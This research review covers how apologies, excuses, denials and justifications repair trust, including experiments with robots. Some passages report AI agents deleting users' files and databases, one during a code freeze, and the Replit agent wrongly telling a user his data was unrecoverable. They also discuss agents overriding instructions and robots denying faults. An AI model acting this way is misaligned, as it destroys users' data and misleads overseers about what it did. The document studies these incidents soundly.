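Denying intention achieves little by itself. The listener stops asking about the speaker's reasons and asks instead whether she had an obligation to prevent the harm and was able to. After deleting a home directory, Claude Opus 5 wrote "Sorry, typo", which only denies intention. The developer can accept that the agent made a slip and still ask why it didn't check the path before running the command. Malle and colleagues think that people seldom succeed by denying the obligation, unless their role exempts them from it, as a programmer's role exempts her from monitoring food safety. People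 often plead ignorance, but this is often not enough, because the listener can reply "You should have known that". The plea works better when the speaker can show that she tried to find out.

The evidence for this order of questions is fairly good, though much of it comes from Malle and his collaborators. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, reviews experiments in which people usually sought information about cause first, then intention, then either reasons or preventability. They revised their blame within about two and a half seconds of learning something new, and their earlier judgement did not noticeably impede the revision. In the psychologist Mark Alicke's model, by contrast, people react to the event and the person at once, then interpret the facts about cause and intention to confirm that reaction. An account would then do less good, because the listener would already be looking for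 grounds to reject it. Malle answers that the support for Alicke's model is mostly indirect, but concedes that people have plenty of room for bias when they imagine what someone could have done. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a published reply to the path model, disputes the fixed order and argues that people go back and forth between blame, cause and what might have happened instead.

Trust also differs from blame in that it concerns the future, so a good excuse can remove blame without restoring trust. Suppose Ana was late because she has an untreatable condition that makes her lose track of time. Ruth should not blame her, because Ana could not have prevented the delay, but Ruth should expect more delays. Replit's agent, which wrongly told Jason Lemkin that his data was beyond recovery, had no access to the documentation on backups. This excuses the wrong answer, but it is also a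 reason to expect more wrong answers until someone supplies the documentation. *The Role Of Causal Attribution Dimensions In Trust Repair* (Tomlinson and Mayer, 2009) allows for this by distinguishing whether a cause lies within the person, whether the person can control it, and whether it is stable. The repeat rates in the calculation above depend mainly on stability, for which the path model has no separate question.

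### Apology against denial

Psychologists have tested replies to accusations more often than they have tested either route directly. Their early results conflicted. People treated a wrongdoer less harshly if he apologised, yet in one experiment a political candidate accused of misconduct won more votes by denying it. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) proposed that the better reply depends on whether the accusation concerns competence or integrity.

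Two hundred business students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. Each student watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told the candidate that, according to a previous employer, she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. In one version the candidate had not known the tax rules, and in the other she had understated the gains on purpose. The candidate then either accepted responsibility, apologised and promised that it would not happen again, or denied the charge and blamed office politics. The students rated her on seven-point scales.

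| Accusation | Reply | Perceived integrity | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Did not know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Did it on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Did it on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 |

An apology worked better when the woman was accused of ignorance, and a denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. The same pattern also appeared in the responsibilities students would give her, but not in how competent they thought she was or in a general measure of their willingness to take a risk on her.

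Kim and colleagues attribute the result to how people interpret a single act. Competent people sometimes fail, so one failure is weak evidence of incompetence. But people assume that an honest person never cheats, so they take one dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty. Later honesty does little to offset it, since cheats also behave honestly when it suits them. Admitting ignorance therefore does little damage to trust and leaves a promise to improve believable, whereas the same promise does very little to repair the much greater damage from admitting fraud.

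The ratings suggest that the apology also worked in a simpler way, by making the candidate look more honest. When the charge was ignorance, the apology raised her perceived integrity by about a point over the denial, but her perceived competence was almost the same after either reply (4.56 and 4.46). The illustrative figures show how a speaker can gain by admitting a weakness if the admission also removes a worse suspicion. If Ana's reply rules out different priorities and leaves the other two causes in proportion, Ruth's expected repeat rate drops from 35% to 20%. If it rules out poor ability instead, the rate drops only to 33%.

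Neither reply repaired trust completely. In a pilot with 71 other students, willingness to hire fell from 5.28 to 3.26 after the charge of ignorance and from 4.84 to 2.00 after the charge of fraud. After the best replies in the main experiment, it was 4.56 and 4.45, respectively. The replies may not explain all of that recovery, because the pilot students gave their second ratings as soon as they had heard the accusation, and no group in the main experiment watched the rest of the interview without a reply.

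In a second experiment, 444 students heard the candidate's reply and then saw a ruling by a state accountancy board that found her either guilty or innocent. Evidence that contradicted the reply generally lowered trust. But a candidate who had denied fraud and was then found guilty scored 2.72 for integrity, against 2.63 for one who had confessed. Kim and colleagues conclude that the penalty for a false denial may be too small to discourage lying. This is true of perceived integrity but less so of the students' willingness to hire the guilty candidate, which was 2.82 if she had denied the fraud and 4.07 if she had admitted it.

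The students also did not fully restore their trust in a candidate who apologised for fraud and then proved innocent. She scored 3.39 for integrity, against 5.30 for one who had truthfully denied it. An agent that takes the blame for a fault in somebody else's tool may look modest, but the apology may be less safe than people tend to think.

The candidate could also have stayed silent. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies, in different settings and with participants from two countries, which found that declining to answer was a poor response to a charge of either dishonesty or incompetence. Disputing guilt matters most when the charge is dishonesty, and showing signs of improvement matters most when it is incompetence, but silence does neither. In the illustrative calculation, if Ana usually offers her excuse when it is true, her silence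 should also raise Ruth's expected repeat rate from 35% to about 49%.

Later work qualifies the advantage of denial. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* reports an experiment with 368 people on how an organisation should respond after an ethical failure. Participants found an apology more credible than an excuse or a refusal, and that credibility helped it repair trust. But an apology also confirms that the speaker was responsible, and the paper describes it as a "double-edged sword". If so, denial should work better than an apology only where people find it reasonably believable. In Kim's first experiment the accusation was hearsay, and the students had nothing to check it against. An agent whose commands are logged can plausibly deny much less.

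The effect of an account may also depend on how long the two parties have known each other. Kim and colleagues studied first meetings, but they cite an earlier experiment in which acknowledging a breach restored cooperation better than denying it after a short series of interactions, while denial worked better after a long one.

Both versions of the interview involved the same misfiled return, and they differed only in whether the recruiter described it as a failure of competence or of integrity. Breaches by AI agents can often be interpreted either way. An agent that deletes a database during a freeze may have misunderstood the freeze or disregarded it, and which of these the owner believes will affect which reply reassures him. Researchers have since tried similar comparisons with robots.

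### Sharing the blame

Those experiments compared an apology, which conceded fault, with a flat denial. A later experiment by the same researchers came closer to testing an excuse. In *When More Blame is Better than Less* (Kim, Dirks and colleagues, 2006), 189 college students each watched one of four filmed scenarios, again about an accountant who had misfiled a return. The accountant always apologised, but she either took all the blame herself (an internal attribution) or put part of it on outside causes (an external attribution). An apology with an external attribution might be "I'm sorry I did it, but it happened because I was misinformed".

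The students trusted her more if she took all the blame for a violation of competence, but for a violation of integrity they trusted her more if she shared the blame. Kim and colleagues noted that people are least inclined to believe an outside cause in integrity cases, where the speaker most needs one. They concluded that even a doubtful excuse is worth offering in these cases because looking dishonest does so much damage.

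An account can lower the expected repeat rate without changing the listener's view of the cause, by making that cause seem less likely to operate again. This could explain the competence result, which seems to contradict the excuse route's prediction that blaming an outside cause helps because it means fewer repeats. Suppose Ana admits that she misjudged the journey and adds that she now checks the traffic before she leaves. If Ruth is certain that poor ability was the cause, but believes that checking cuts its repeat rate from 40% to 10%, she expects fewer repeats than the 22% she would have expected after the excuse. Blaming the traffic would have given Ruth no reason to expect Ana to change. On this reading, taking the blame helps when the speaker can fix the fault and the listener believes that she will.

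*Sorry seems to be the hardest word* supports the part of the result about competence in a different setting, product failure. In its experiment, consumers thought better of a brand when its maker blamed itself and worse of it when the maker blamed outside causes.

### Excuses against justifications

None of these experiments tested a justification. The accountant never argued that understating the gains was the right thing to do. Research on fairness at work does compare excuses and justifications directly. *To Justify or Excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003), a meta-analysis of this research, pooled the results from 54 independent samples. It examined how explanations affected people's judgements of fairness, and whether people then cooperated, retaliated or withdrew.

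Explanations had strong effects on all of these, and excuses helped more than justifications. Explanations mattered more when the outcome was bad for the listener. PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication on workplace benefits, concluded that managers did better to deny responsibility or plead mitigating circumstances, as long as the circumstances were believable.

Shaw and colleagues worked from fairness theory, according to which people assign blame by asking whether they would have been better off if the decision-maker had acted differently, whether she could have done so, and whether she should have. A decision-maker who gives an excuse denies that she could have acted differently, while one who gives a justification denies that she should have. The justification is harder to accept for someone the decision has just hurt. Employees who have taken a pay cut can accept that the firm had no money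 without changing their minds about what they deserve, but to accept that the cut was right, they have to agree that some other purpose was worth more than their pay. This also fits the point about repeats, since a manager who says the cut was right has given her staff reason to expect another whenever the same purpose requires it.

*Explanations*, a study of how firms recover from poor service, supports the ranking. It found that apologies and excuses satisfied customers more than justifications did, but only when customers thought the explanation was of high quality. Similarly, an excuse that Ana would offer whatever the cause does not reassure Ruth.

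The meta-analysis is the best evidence comparing excuses with justifications, but its outcomes were fairness and people's reactions to a decision, not trust in the speaker. Employees may forgive an unavoidable pay cut and still look for a job at a firm less likely to run out of money. The average also doesn't show that an excuse is better in every case. Ruth would probably prefer the hospital justification to the closed motorway excuse, because she shares the value Ana appeals to. Few of the managers' decisions in that research are likely to have had such a good reason.

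## Experiments on accounts given by robots and AI systems

What a robot says after a mistake changes people's trust in it, but only slightly. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan pooled 22 experiments with 3,763 participants, all of which included a comparison group whose robot made no attempt to repair trust. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that the attempts had a statistically significant effect, one that chance alone would seldom produce, and that apologies and explanations worked best. But with thousands of participants, a statistical test can detect a difference too small to change anyone's decision, and Esterwood called this effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

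Ferrin and colleagues found that silence was a poor response when a person was accused, but a robot seems to lose little by staying silent. Perhaps people assume that an engineer chose the robot's words in advance, and so learn nothing from them about what caused this particular mistake. Participants in robot experiments also tend to see the robot at work. Someone who has watched a robot fetch seven right boxes and three wrong ones has better evidence of its reliability than anything it could say, whereas the students in Kim's first experiment had only a rumour and the candidate's reply to go on.

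The results behind this small average also conflict. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it did not. The experiments use different robots, tasks and breaches of trust, and researchers define the same kinds of reply differently.

### What the labels cover

Most of this research sorts a robot's replies into apologies, denials, explanations and promises. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) defines an apology as an expression of regret or remorse. An explanation is supposed to repair trust by informing the listener. A denial rejects culpability and is meant to establish complete innocence "by shifting blame onto another entity".

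Many denials are excuses by Scott and Lyman's definition, because they admit that something went wrong and reject only the responsibility for it. For example, if a robot brings the wrong box and then insists that it picked the right one, so something else must have gone wrong, researchers would call its account a denial, but it also fits the definition of an excuse.

"Explanation" is an even looser term, since it can cover concessions, excuses and justifications. The robots in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gave two short explanations for failed deliveries. One was "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery", which is a concession that names a cause. The other blamed a power problem, which is an excuse. If a robot explained that it had knowingly taken a risk to save time, it would be giving a justification.

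| Label in robot research | What the robot tells the person | Type of account |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | It is sorry that it brought the wrong box | Concession |
| Denial | It picked the right box, so something else went wrong | Denial or excuse |
| Explanation | It mixed up the room numbers | Concession that names a cause |
| Explanation | It had a power problem | Excuse |
| Explanation | It took a risk because time was short | Justification |
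| Promise | It will do better next time | Usually an implied concession |

The meta-analysis therefore can't show whether a robot should excuse or justify its behavior. It found that explanations work comparatively well, but that result may come from excuses, justifications or concessions. Other excuses were counted as denials, where they raise or lower the average.

*The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that "justification of the mistake" repaired trust in a robot, as did a promise to improve and a denial. But this may not be justification in Scott and Lyman's sense. A speaker who calls an act a mistake concedes that it was wrong, so in their terms she can only excuse it.

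It is more useful to sort explanations by the cause they name. *When Robots Say No* (Bai and Chen, 2025) did this in a navigation task. When the robot departed from a person's directive, it either gave no explanation or cited a failure of integrity, a failure of ability or an external cause.

One reply can also contain several kinds of account. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* found that long explanations were best at repairing trust after a failure, while denial was best at preventing trust from falling. In one of the long explanations, the robot blamed a smudge on its cameras, then added that a member of staff had cleaned the lens and that the mistake would not happen again. The study treats long explanations as more detailed versions of short ones, but this one combines an excuse with a report of a repair and a promise. The report of the repair may explain most of its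 effect, because once the lens is clean, the smudge is no longer a reason to expect another wrong delivery.

### Repeated mistakes

Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work on a task with a robot that sometimes made mistakes and followed each one with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported that after three mistakes none of these replies had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness.

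*When Robots Say No* suggests that the mistakes may have come too close together for trust to recover between them. Full restoration of trust is also a demanding standard. A person who first assumes that a robot almost always brings the right box, and then watches it fail three times in ten, should trust it less, and an account that restored her original opinion would mislead her.

Promises carry a further risk. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which proposes a system for detecting and repairing robots' failures with guidance from a language model, reviews evidence that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as breaches accumulate. Trust drops more sharply after a robot breaks a promise than after a simpler reply. This makes sense, since someone who believed the promise thought another failure was less likely, and learns from the next one that she should not have. Nesset, Romeo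 and colleagues, in *Robot Broken Promise?*, tested apologies for repeated failures with promises or warnings attached. A warning commits a robot to less, because another failure only confirms it.

*WSM-Aware HRI* also describes experiments in which an apology that accepted the blame did better than a denial. In some conditions, a denial did worse than no reply. Accepting the blame worked across several types of failure, though failures of logic damaged trust more than others. Kim and colleagues found the same preference when people judged an accountant's competence, but the reverse when her integrity was in question. Most robot experiments involve failures of competence, so they provide little evidence about what a robot should do after a breach that looks deliberate.

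The timing of an account also matters. *When Robots Say No* cites an experiment in which a robot guided people out of a building in a simulated emergency after failing them earlier. More people followed the robot if it tried to repair their trust during the emergency than if it had tried straight after the failure. An account may help most when the listener is about to decide whether to rely on the speaker again.

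### Whether people think the robot can feel

Some people doubt that a robot can be sorry. In an online experiment, 400 participants checked boxes that a virtual warehouse robot had picked, comparing serial numbers before approving each one. In four groups, the robot got the third, sixth and ninth of its ten boxes wrong. After each mistake, it apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent, depending on the group. A fifth group worked with a robot that made no mistakes.

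Before starting, the participants rated how capable the robot was of conscious experience, such as emotion and pain, and of intentional agency, such as planning and self-control. Apologies and denials worked better on people who attributed more experience to the robot, and kept working on them through the repeated mistakes. Belief in the robot's agency had no detectable effect on how well any of the replies worked, although a promise would seem to depend on it.

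The researchers measured these beliefs but did not change them, so the people who credited the robot with feelings may have differed from the rest in some other way. If the beliefs were responsible, a designer could make a robot's apologies more effective by making it seem more capable of feeling, without making it more reliable. The word "panicked" in the Replit agent's reply might have this effect. A reader who pictures an agent in distress may accept its apology more readily than one who pictures a program predicting text, though both have the same evidence about whether it will delete another database.

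### Moral breaches and compensation

A breach that looks selfish damages trust more than one that looks incompetent, even when the loss is the same. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) describes a search game that compares the two while keeping the loss constant. A person and a robot look for targets separately, and the person can't watch the robot. After each round, she decides whether to add the robot's score to the team's, and only then sees which targets it chose. An incompetent robot picks red targets, which lose the team 100 points. A selfish robot picks pink targets, which also lose the team 100 points but add 100 to the robot's own score.

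*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which participants worked with a robot that repeatedly committed either moral or performance violations. The robot then responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation, an offer of compensation or silence. Moral violations damaged moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than performance violations did. Compensation was the most effective reply, increasing trust and willingness to collaborate and reducing discomfort.

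Compensation is an act rather than an account, though it implies a concession. It reduces the loss, so the listener benefits whatever they believe about the cause. If Ana pays for the taxi that Ruth had to take, Ruth has less to fear from lending the car again, whatever made Ana late. The nearest equivalent for an agent that has deleted files is to recover them. William Baude's agent suggested restoring his from Dropbox, which may have helped him more than its remarks about carelessness.

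Selfish robots are convenient for experimenters but are a poor model of most AI agents that break instructions. PocketOS's agent, for example, gained nothing by deleting the company's data. Esterwood and Robert (2022) observed that researchers had not explicitly examined violations of benevolence by robots. They suggested that a robot might commit one by undermining one teammate to help another, ignoring feedback, or acting in direct conflict with what a person wants. An agent that overrides a user's instruction so it can finish the task commits the last kind of violation, and it can give a real reason for it.

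### An error compared with a choice

The closest thing to a direct test of a robot's excuse against its justification is *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), which used a simulated military mission. The researchers recruited 47 people, mostly Dutch undergraduates, and analysed data from 44 after technical problems with the other three. Each participant played a scout in an environment that looked like a first-person shooter game and had to inspect an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible, following a partner who could detect explosives. The partner was a human soldier for half of the participants and a four-legged robot for the other half. An experimenter in the next room steered both.

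The partner gave three instructions per mission. The first led the scout safely past an explosive. Shortly after the second, an explosive went off a few metres ahead, startling but not harming the scout. The scout filled in a questionnaire about the partner, resumed the mission and then heard the partner explain what had happened. The partner then gave the third instruction, and the scout completed another questionnaire before finding out whether that instruction was sound.

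In one mission the partner blamed an error, telling the scout "I failed to advise you correctly" and "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive". In the other it explained its advice as a choice, saying "I advised you to take the quickest route because we had to keep moving". Both explanations acknowledged that the advice had exposed the scout to danger. Every participant completed both missions with the same type of partner, and the researchers varied which explanation came first.

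The participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5. These are the averages for all 44.

| Judgement | Partner's explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence | Choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
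| Integrity | Error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The error explanation raised all three ratings and brought benevolence and integrity almost back to their starting levels. The choice explanation raised the ability rating, had no clear effect on integrity, and lowered benevolence by a further half point. Participants also liked the partner less when it had made a choice, though they thought it equally intelligent. They were somewhat less willing to take it on another mission, but the difference was not statistically significant.

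The results were much the same for human and robot partners. With either partner, average benevolence ended at 3.8 after the error explanation and 2.7 after the choice explanation. Kox and colleagues had expected a difference, because earlier research suggested that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. But groups of 22 are too small to rule out a moderate difference, and the human soldier was also an animated figure on a screen.

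The fall in benevolence fits the idea that a justification does harm when the listener rejects it. The scout could suppose that the explosion was an accident until her partner explained that it had put her in danger to save time. The explanation gave her reason to think it might do so again.

The rise in judgements of ability after the error explanation is harder to explain. A weak sensor is a stable cause of failure. Nobody had replaced it, and the scout was about to follow the same partner through the same dangerous ground, so the excuse should have given her little comfort. Kox and colleagues had predicted that it would improve judgements of ability less than the other judgements. They suggest that people may take an admission of failure as a sign that the partner understands what went wrong and can learn from it. They also found that some participants thought of the partner and its sensor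 as separate. One wrote that the soldier had "trusted his device", and another wrote of the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect".

People can similarly divide blame between an AI agent's model and the tools it uses. If an agent blames a deletion on a faulty file-handling tool, users might still consider it competent, even if it will keep using that tool. That would be a mistake, because the risk to their files comes from the model and the tool together.

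### How far the comparison can be trusted

Neither explanation was a pure example of its type. In the error condition, the robot accepted fault by saying "I failed to advise you correctly" before it mentioned the sensor, which Kox and colleagues think may have turned the explanation into an apology. The condition therefore tested a concession combined with an excuse. An excuse that mentioned only the sensor might have done worse.

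The choice explanation was a weak justification. The partner accepted that it had chosen the route and gave a reason, but it did not argue that the reason was good enough. It did not mention what the team would have lost by arriving late or why the scout should bear the risk. The scout's orders called for both speed and thoroughness, and the partner's job was to steer the scout away from explosives. The partner also disclosed its priorities only after the explosion. Kox and colleagues suspect that this seemed dishonest and may partly explain why integrity did not recover. They recommend an experiment in which the partner announces its priorities before setting out.

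Every group heard an explanation after the explosion, so the experiment can't show how much of any recovery came from the partner's words. The partner's perceived ability rose by a similar amount after both explanations, but the scouts may have been reassured by walking on for a while without another explosion. The lack of a control group matters less for perceived benevolence, which rose after one explanation and fell after the other over the same stretch of the mission.

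Kox and colleagues advise caution about the most important pattern, which involves the type of explanation, the time of the rating and the judgement being rated together, because the sample was small for it. They add that soldiers, whose training may put the mission ahead of personal safety, might have reacted differently from students. The scouts also placed more trust in whichever partner came first. In first missions alone, average trust was 3.6 with the error explanation and 3.4 with the choice explanation. The gap is modest, but the averages include two questionnaires that the scouts completed before hearing any explanation.

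The scouts also had orders to stay close to their partner. They could rate it as uncaring but could not refuse to follow it, so the ratings do not show what they would have done if free to leave.

### When a justification might work

Bertram Malle, who helped develop the path model of blame, and the psychologist Elizabeth Phillips are more optimistic about justifications. They hypothesize that a robot's justifications reduce moral criticism and preserve trust, whereas mere explanations do not. An explanation tells people the robot's reason for acting, while a justification also connects that reason to a norm they accept, so they can see why the reason was good enough.

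By that standard, the partner in Kox's experiment may have given a mere explanation. "We had to keep moving" is a reason, but it doesn't appeal to any principle that would entitle one teammate to endanger another. If so, the experiment shows that a robot gains nothing by admitting that it took a deliberate risk without defending the decision. Malle and Phillips could accept that result. An experiment that challenged their view would have to give the partner a better argument, such as that wounded soldiers were waiting at the end of the route.

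A good argument works only on listeners who share the norm behind it, and people do not apply the same norms to robots as to humans. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people in all. Participants expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and they blamed the robot more than a human if it did not. They blamed a human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing. People may therefore be more receptive when a robot says it harmed one person to save several than when a human says the same, but Kox's partner had saved nobody as far as the scout knew.

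*Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, about rescues in which doing nothing was not an option. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who were to blame for the accident. If a robot justified the second choice by saying that it saved more lives, it would be appealing to a norm that its listeners ranked below protecting the innocent.

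The effect of a justification also depends on whether the listener was the person harmed. Someone reading about a runaway train is judging a stranger's fate and can take time to weigh the reasons, whereas Kox's participants were judging a partner that had just led them towards an explosive. The research on pay cuts suggested the same difficulty in persuading people who had been harmed. The owner of a deleted database is in a similar position to Kox's participants. If an agent told Jer Crane that it had put fixing a login problem ahead of the safety of PocketOS's data, an outsider might accept that the goal was reasonable, but Crane would still have lost the data.

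Part of the disagreement may also come from what researchers measure. Moral criticism concerns whether the robot did wrong, while the benevolence scale that Kox and colleagues used includes whether the partner "would act in my best interest". A scout could decide that the partner was right to hurry but still disagree with that item, because the partner had just told her that it put the mission first. The justification would then reduce blame and also lower her rating of the partner's benevolence, so the two results would not contradict each other. Which of the two counts as repaired trust depends on what the listener has to decide next. A commander choosing a guide for the whole platoon might want one that puts the mission first, even if a scout might not want it as her own guide.

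A justification must also be believable. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) found that people trusted a robot less when it gave eating cookies with friends as its reason, though they considered the same reason plausible from a human.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping the breach the same and varying who it harms and what the robot says. Some participants would hear a bare excuse, others a reason without a defence, others a full appeal to a norm they had endorsed beforehand, and the rest nothing. If Malle and Phillips are right, the full appeal should reduce blame more than the reason without a defence. If being the victim is what matters, even the full appeal should fail with the people who were harmed.

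### Agents that write their own accounts

Most robots in these experiments spoke lines a researcher had written. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of apologies by AI systems in general, draws on much of this research, including Esterwood and Robert's work on repeated mistakes. Robots are a reasonable starting point because a chatbot's apology raises the same doubts about whether anyone is sorry. But a language-model agent differs from a scripted robot in ways that could make its accounts more or less effective.

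An AI agent can fit its account to the incident. The warehouse robot repeated one sentence after every wrong box, while PocketOS's agent mentioned the mismatched credentials that had preceded the deletion. The delivery experiment suggests that a specific account can help, at least if it comes with a repair. Users can also ask the agent follow-up questions, whereas Kox's scouts could hear their partner but not reply. Questioning might expose a weak excuse or draw out a more persuasive one.

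However, people who use agents for months will see far more than three failures. If apologies lose their effect after a few wrong boxes, an agent that apologises for every error could quickly exhaust its user's patience. Users may also have read nearly identical apologies from the same model to other people, which would make their own seem less like a response to what happened to them. *WSM-Aware HRI* argues that a robot should consider safety, the norms involved and the history of the interaction when choosing a reply, as well as the wording. A language model could do some of this if the session record includes earlier failures, but an agent that starts each session with an empty record could not take account of an apology it made for the same thing last week.

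The user of a real agent also has more evidence to check an account against, such as a log of the agent's commands. Participants in Kox's experiment had only the partner's own words to tell an error from a choice, because the explosion was the same in both missions.

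## Whether a repaired relationship leads to cooperation

A rating, like those Kox's scouts gave their partner, records what the listener thinks of the speaker. It doesn't show whether the listener will cooperate with the speaker again or whether the speaker will behave better.

One of these outcomes can occur without the others. Ruth might lend Ana the car again without thinking any better of her, because she needs Ana to feed her cat next week. Ana might then bring the car back late, at nine. For someone whose agent has deleted a database, the agent's next action matters more than his opinion of its apology.

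### Why a free apology may be uninformative

Researchers often use the prisoner's dilemma to study cooperation. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In one version, they collect penalty points and want as few as possible. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 6. If only one defects, she gets none and the other gets 10. A player does better by defecting whatever her partner does, since she gets 0 instead of 2 if her partner cooperates, and 6 instead of 10 if the partner defects. But if both players reason this way, they get 6 points each when they could have had 2.

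In a single round, a self-interested player should ignore what her partner says, because defecting is better whatever the partner does. Over many rounds, her expectations about her partner matter, because defecting now may lose her the partner's cooperation later. Suppose Ana has defected against Ruth, and Ruth will defect in every remaining round unless she forgives Ana. Ana may be a cooperator, who will cooperate from now on if forgiven, or an exploiter, who will defect again at once.

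Forgiveness is worth 4 points a round to a cooperator, who would otherwise get 2 instead of 6. It is worth 6 points to an exploiter in the next round, when she would otherwise get none instead of 6, and nothing after that if Ruth doesn't forgive twice. Both want forgiveness, so both will apologise if apologising loses them no points. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it loses the sender nothing and it can't be verified. Ruth learns nothing from the apology, just as she learned nothing from an excuse that Ana would give whatever the cause.

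An apology that requires no sacrifice can still be informative if exploiters dislike lying or don't bother to apologise. But then Ruth is relying on facts about exploiters that she can't learn from the apology.

### How much an apology has to cost

Now suppose that Ana has to give up some points to apologise, and that Ruth forgives her if she does. An exploiter will give up fewer than 6 points, because 6 is all she can gain from being forgiven. A cooperator with five rounds left will give up as many as 20, because she gains 4 in each round. If an apology requires 10 points, a cooperator will apologise and an exploiter won't, so Ruth can tell them apart. Any number between 6 and 20 would work. In general, an apology must require more points than an exploiter would gain from being forgiven and fewer than a cooperator would gain.

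Sometimes no cost meets this condition. With one round left, a cooperator gains 4 points from forgiveness and an exploiter gains 6, so any cost that deters the exploiter also deters the cooperator. With two rounds left, only costs between 6 and 8 work. The range widens as more rounds remain. *Apologies as Signals* (Ho, 2012) derives related results from a more general model, in which people apologise more often in long relationships and early in a relationship.

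A patient exploiter is harder to exclude. If Ana plans to cooperate for four rounds and defect in the fifth, forgiveness saves her 22 points, more than it saves an honest cooperator. Ruth can then infer from the paid apology only that Ana values the relationship for now, though Ruth still gets four rounds of cooperation.

### Excuses and amends between people

Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002), in *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, tested the effects of words and amends on 225 students. After reading a text on the benefits of cooperation, each student played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for a chance to win $10. The opponent was a computer program, which the students believed was another student. The program cooperated for 5 or 15 rounds and then defected. Students then read either an excuse, "I didn't mean to do that; the experimenter took the wrong card", or an admission that the player had meant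 it and was "just trying to do a little better for myself". The admission gives a reason without defending the defection as right, so it is closer to a concession than to a justification.

After several more defections, the program apologised and proposed a return to cooperation. It offered only words in some groups, while in others it offered amends by cooperating for one or two rounds while the student defected. The experimenter then announced the last five rounds, in which a purely self-interested player has no reason to cooperate. Students who had received only words cooperated in an average of 2.16 of those rounds, compared with 3.50 after one round of amends and 3.32 after two.

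Every group received an apology, so the experiment can't show how much of the cooperation after words alone came from the words. The comparison with amends is sounder, but the other player's sacrifice may not explain the difference. Each player earned 0.03 points a round when both defected, and a player who cooperated while her partner defected earned nothing. In a round of amends, she therefore gave up 0.03 points compared with continued mutual defection. An exploiter could easily have done that to win back a partner and take 4 points from him in the next round. The student may have cooperated because the amends repaid him 4 points, or because the other player had cooperated first.

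The excuse did no better overall than the admission. In groups where the program asked what it would take to restore cooperation, without naming a price, the result depended on how long the two had been cooperating. After 5 rounds of cooperation, students cooperated in 3.60 of the last five rounds following an admission of intent and in 2.32 following the excuse. After 15 rounds, the figures were 2.48 for the admission and 3.2 for the excuse, but that difference was not statistically significant. Some students didn't believe the excuse, and one wrote, "Yeah, right. I bet he took the wrong card".

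The students' feelings only weakly predicted their choices. Among those who had received only words or a fixed offer of amends, cooperation in the last five rounds had a correlation of 0.23 with positive feelings (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and close to zero with negative feelings. A student could stay angry and still cooperate out of self-interest. Bottom and colleagues caution that they asked about feelings over the whole game, which could hide a change of mood after the amends.

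Cheap talk also works more often than theory predicts. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) observe that people known to have breached trust often persuade strangers to trust them again with promises and apologies. *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. The most effective apology came with a coupon for a future trip, but some apologies, particularly repeated ones, were worse than sending nothing.

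### A robot that broke its promise

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, in *I Don't Believe You*, recorded what people did to a robot as well as how they rated it. Each of 82 participants sat opposite a small humanoid robot called Echo and played ten rounds of a tablet game against it, scoring points by shooting asteroids. Occasionally one player received a power-up, which could either blast every asteroid on the screen or immobilise the opponent for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to immobilise the participant, but it did so during that round.

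Echo immediately said either that it had hit the wrong button or "Yes! You're immobilized!" When the round ended, it either apologised or denied pushing the button. In the next round, the participant received a power-up and could retaliate.

| What Echo exclaimed | What Echo said after the round | Participants who immobilised Echo in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| It had hit the wrong button | Apology | 14% |
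| It had hit the wrong button | Denial | 29% |
| Delight | Apology | 30% |
| Delight | Denial | 60% |

The apology for pressing the wrong button drew the least retaliation. It was also an excuse, since it accepted fault but blamed an accident. Retaliation was most common when Echo celebrated and then denied everything.

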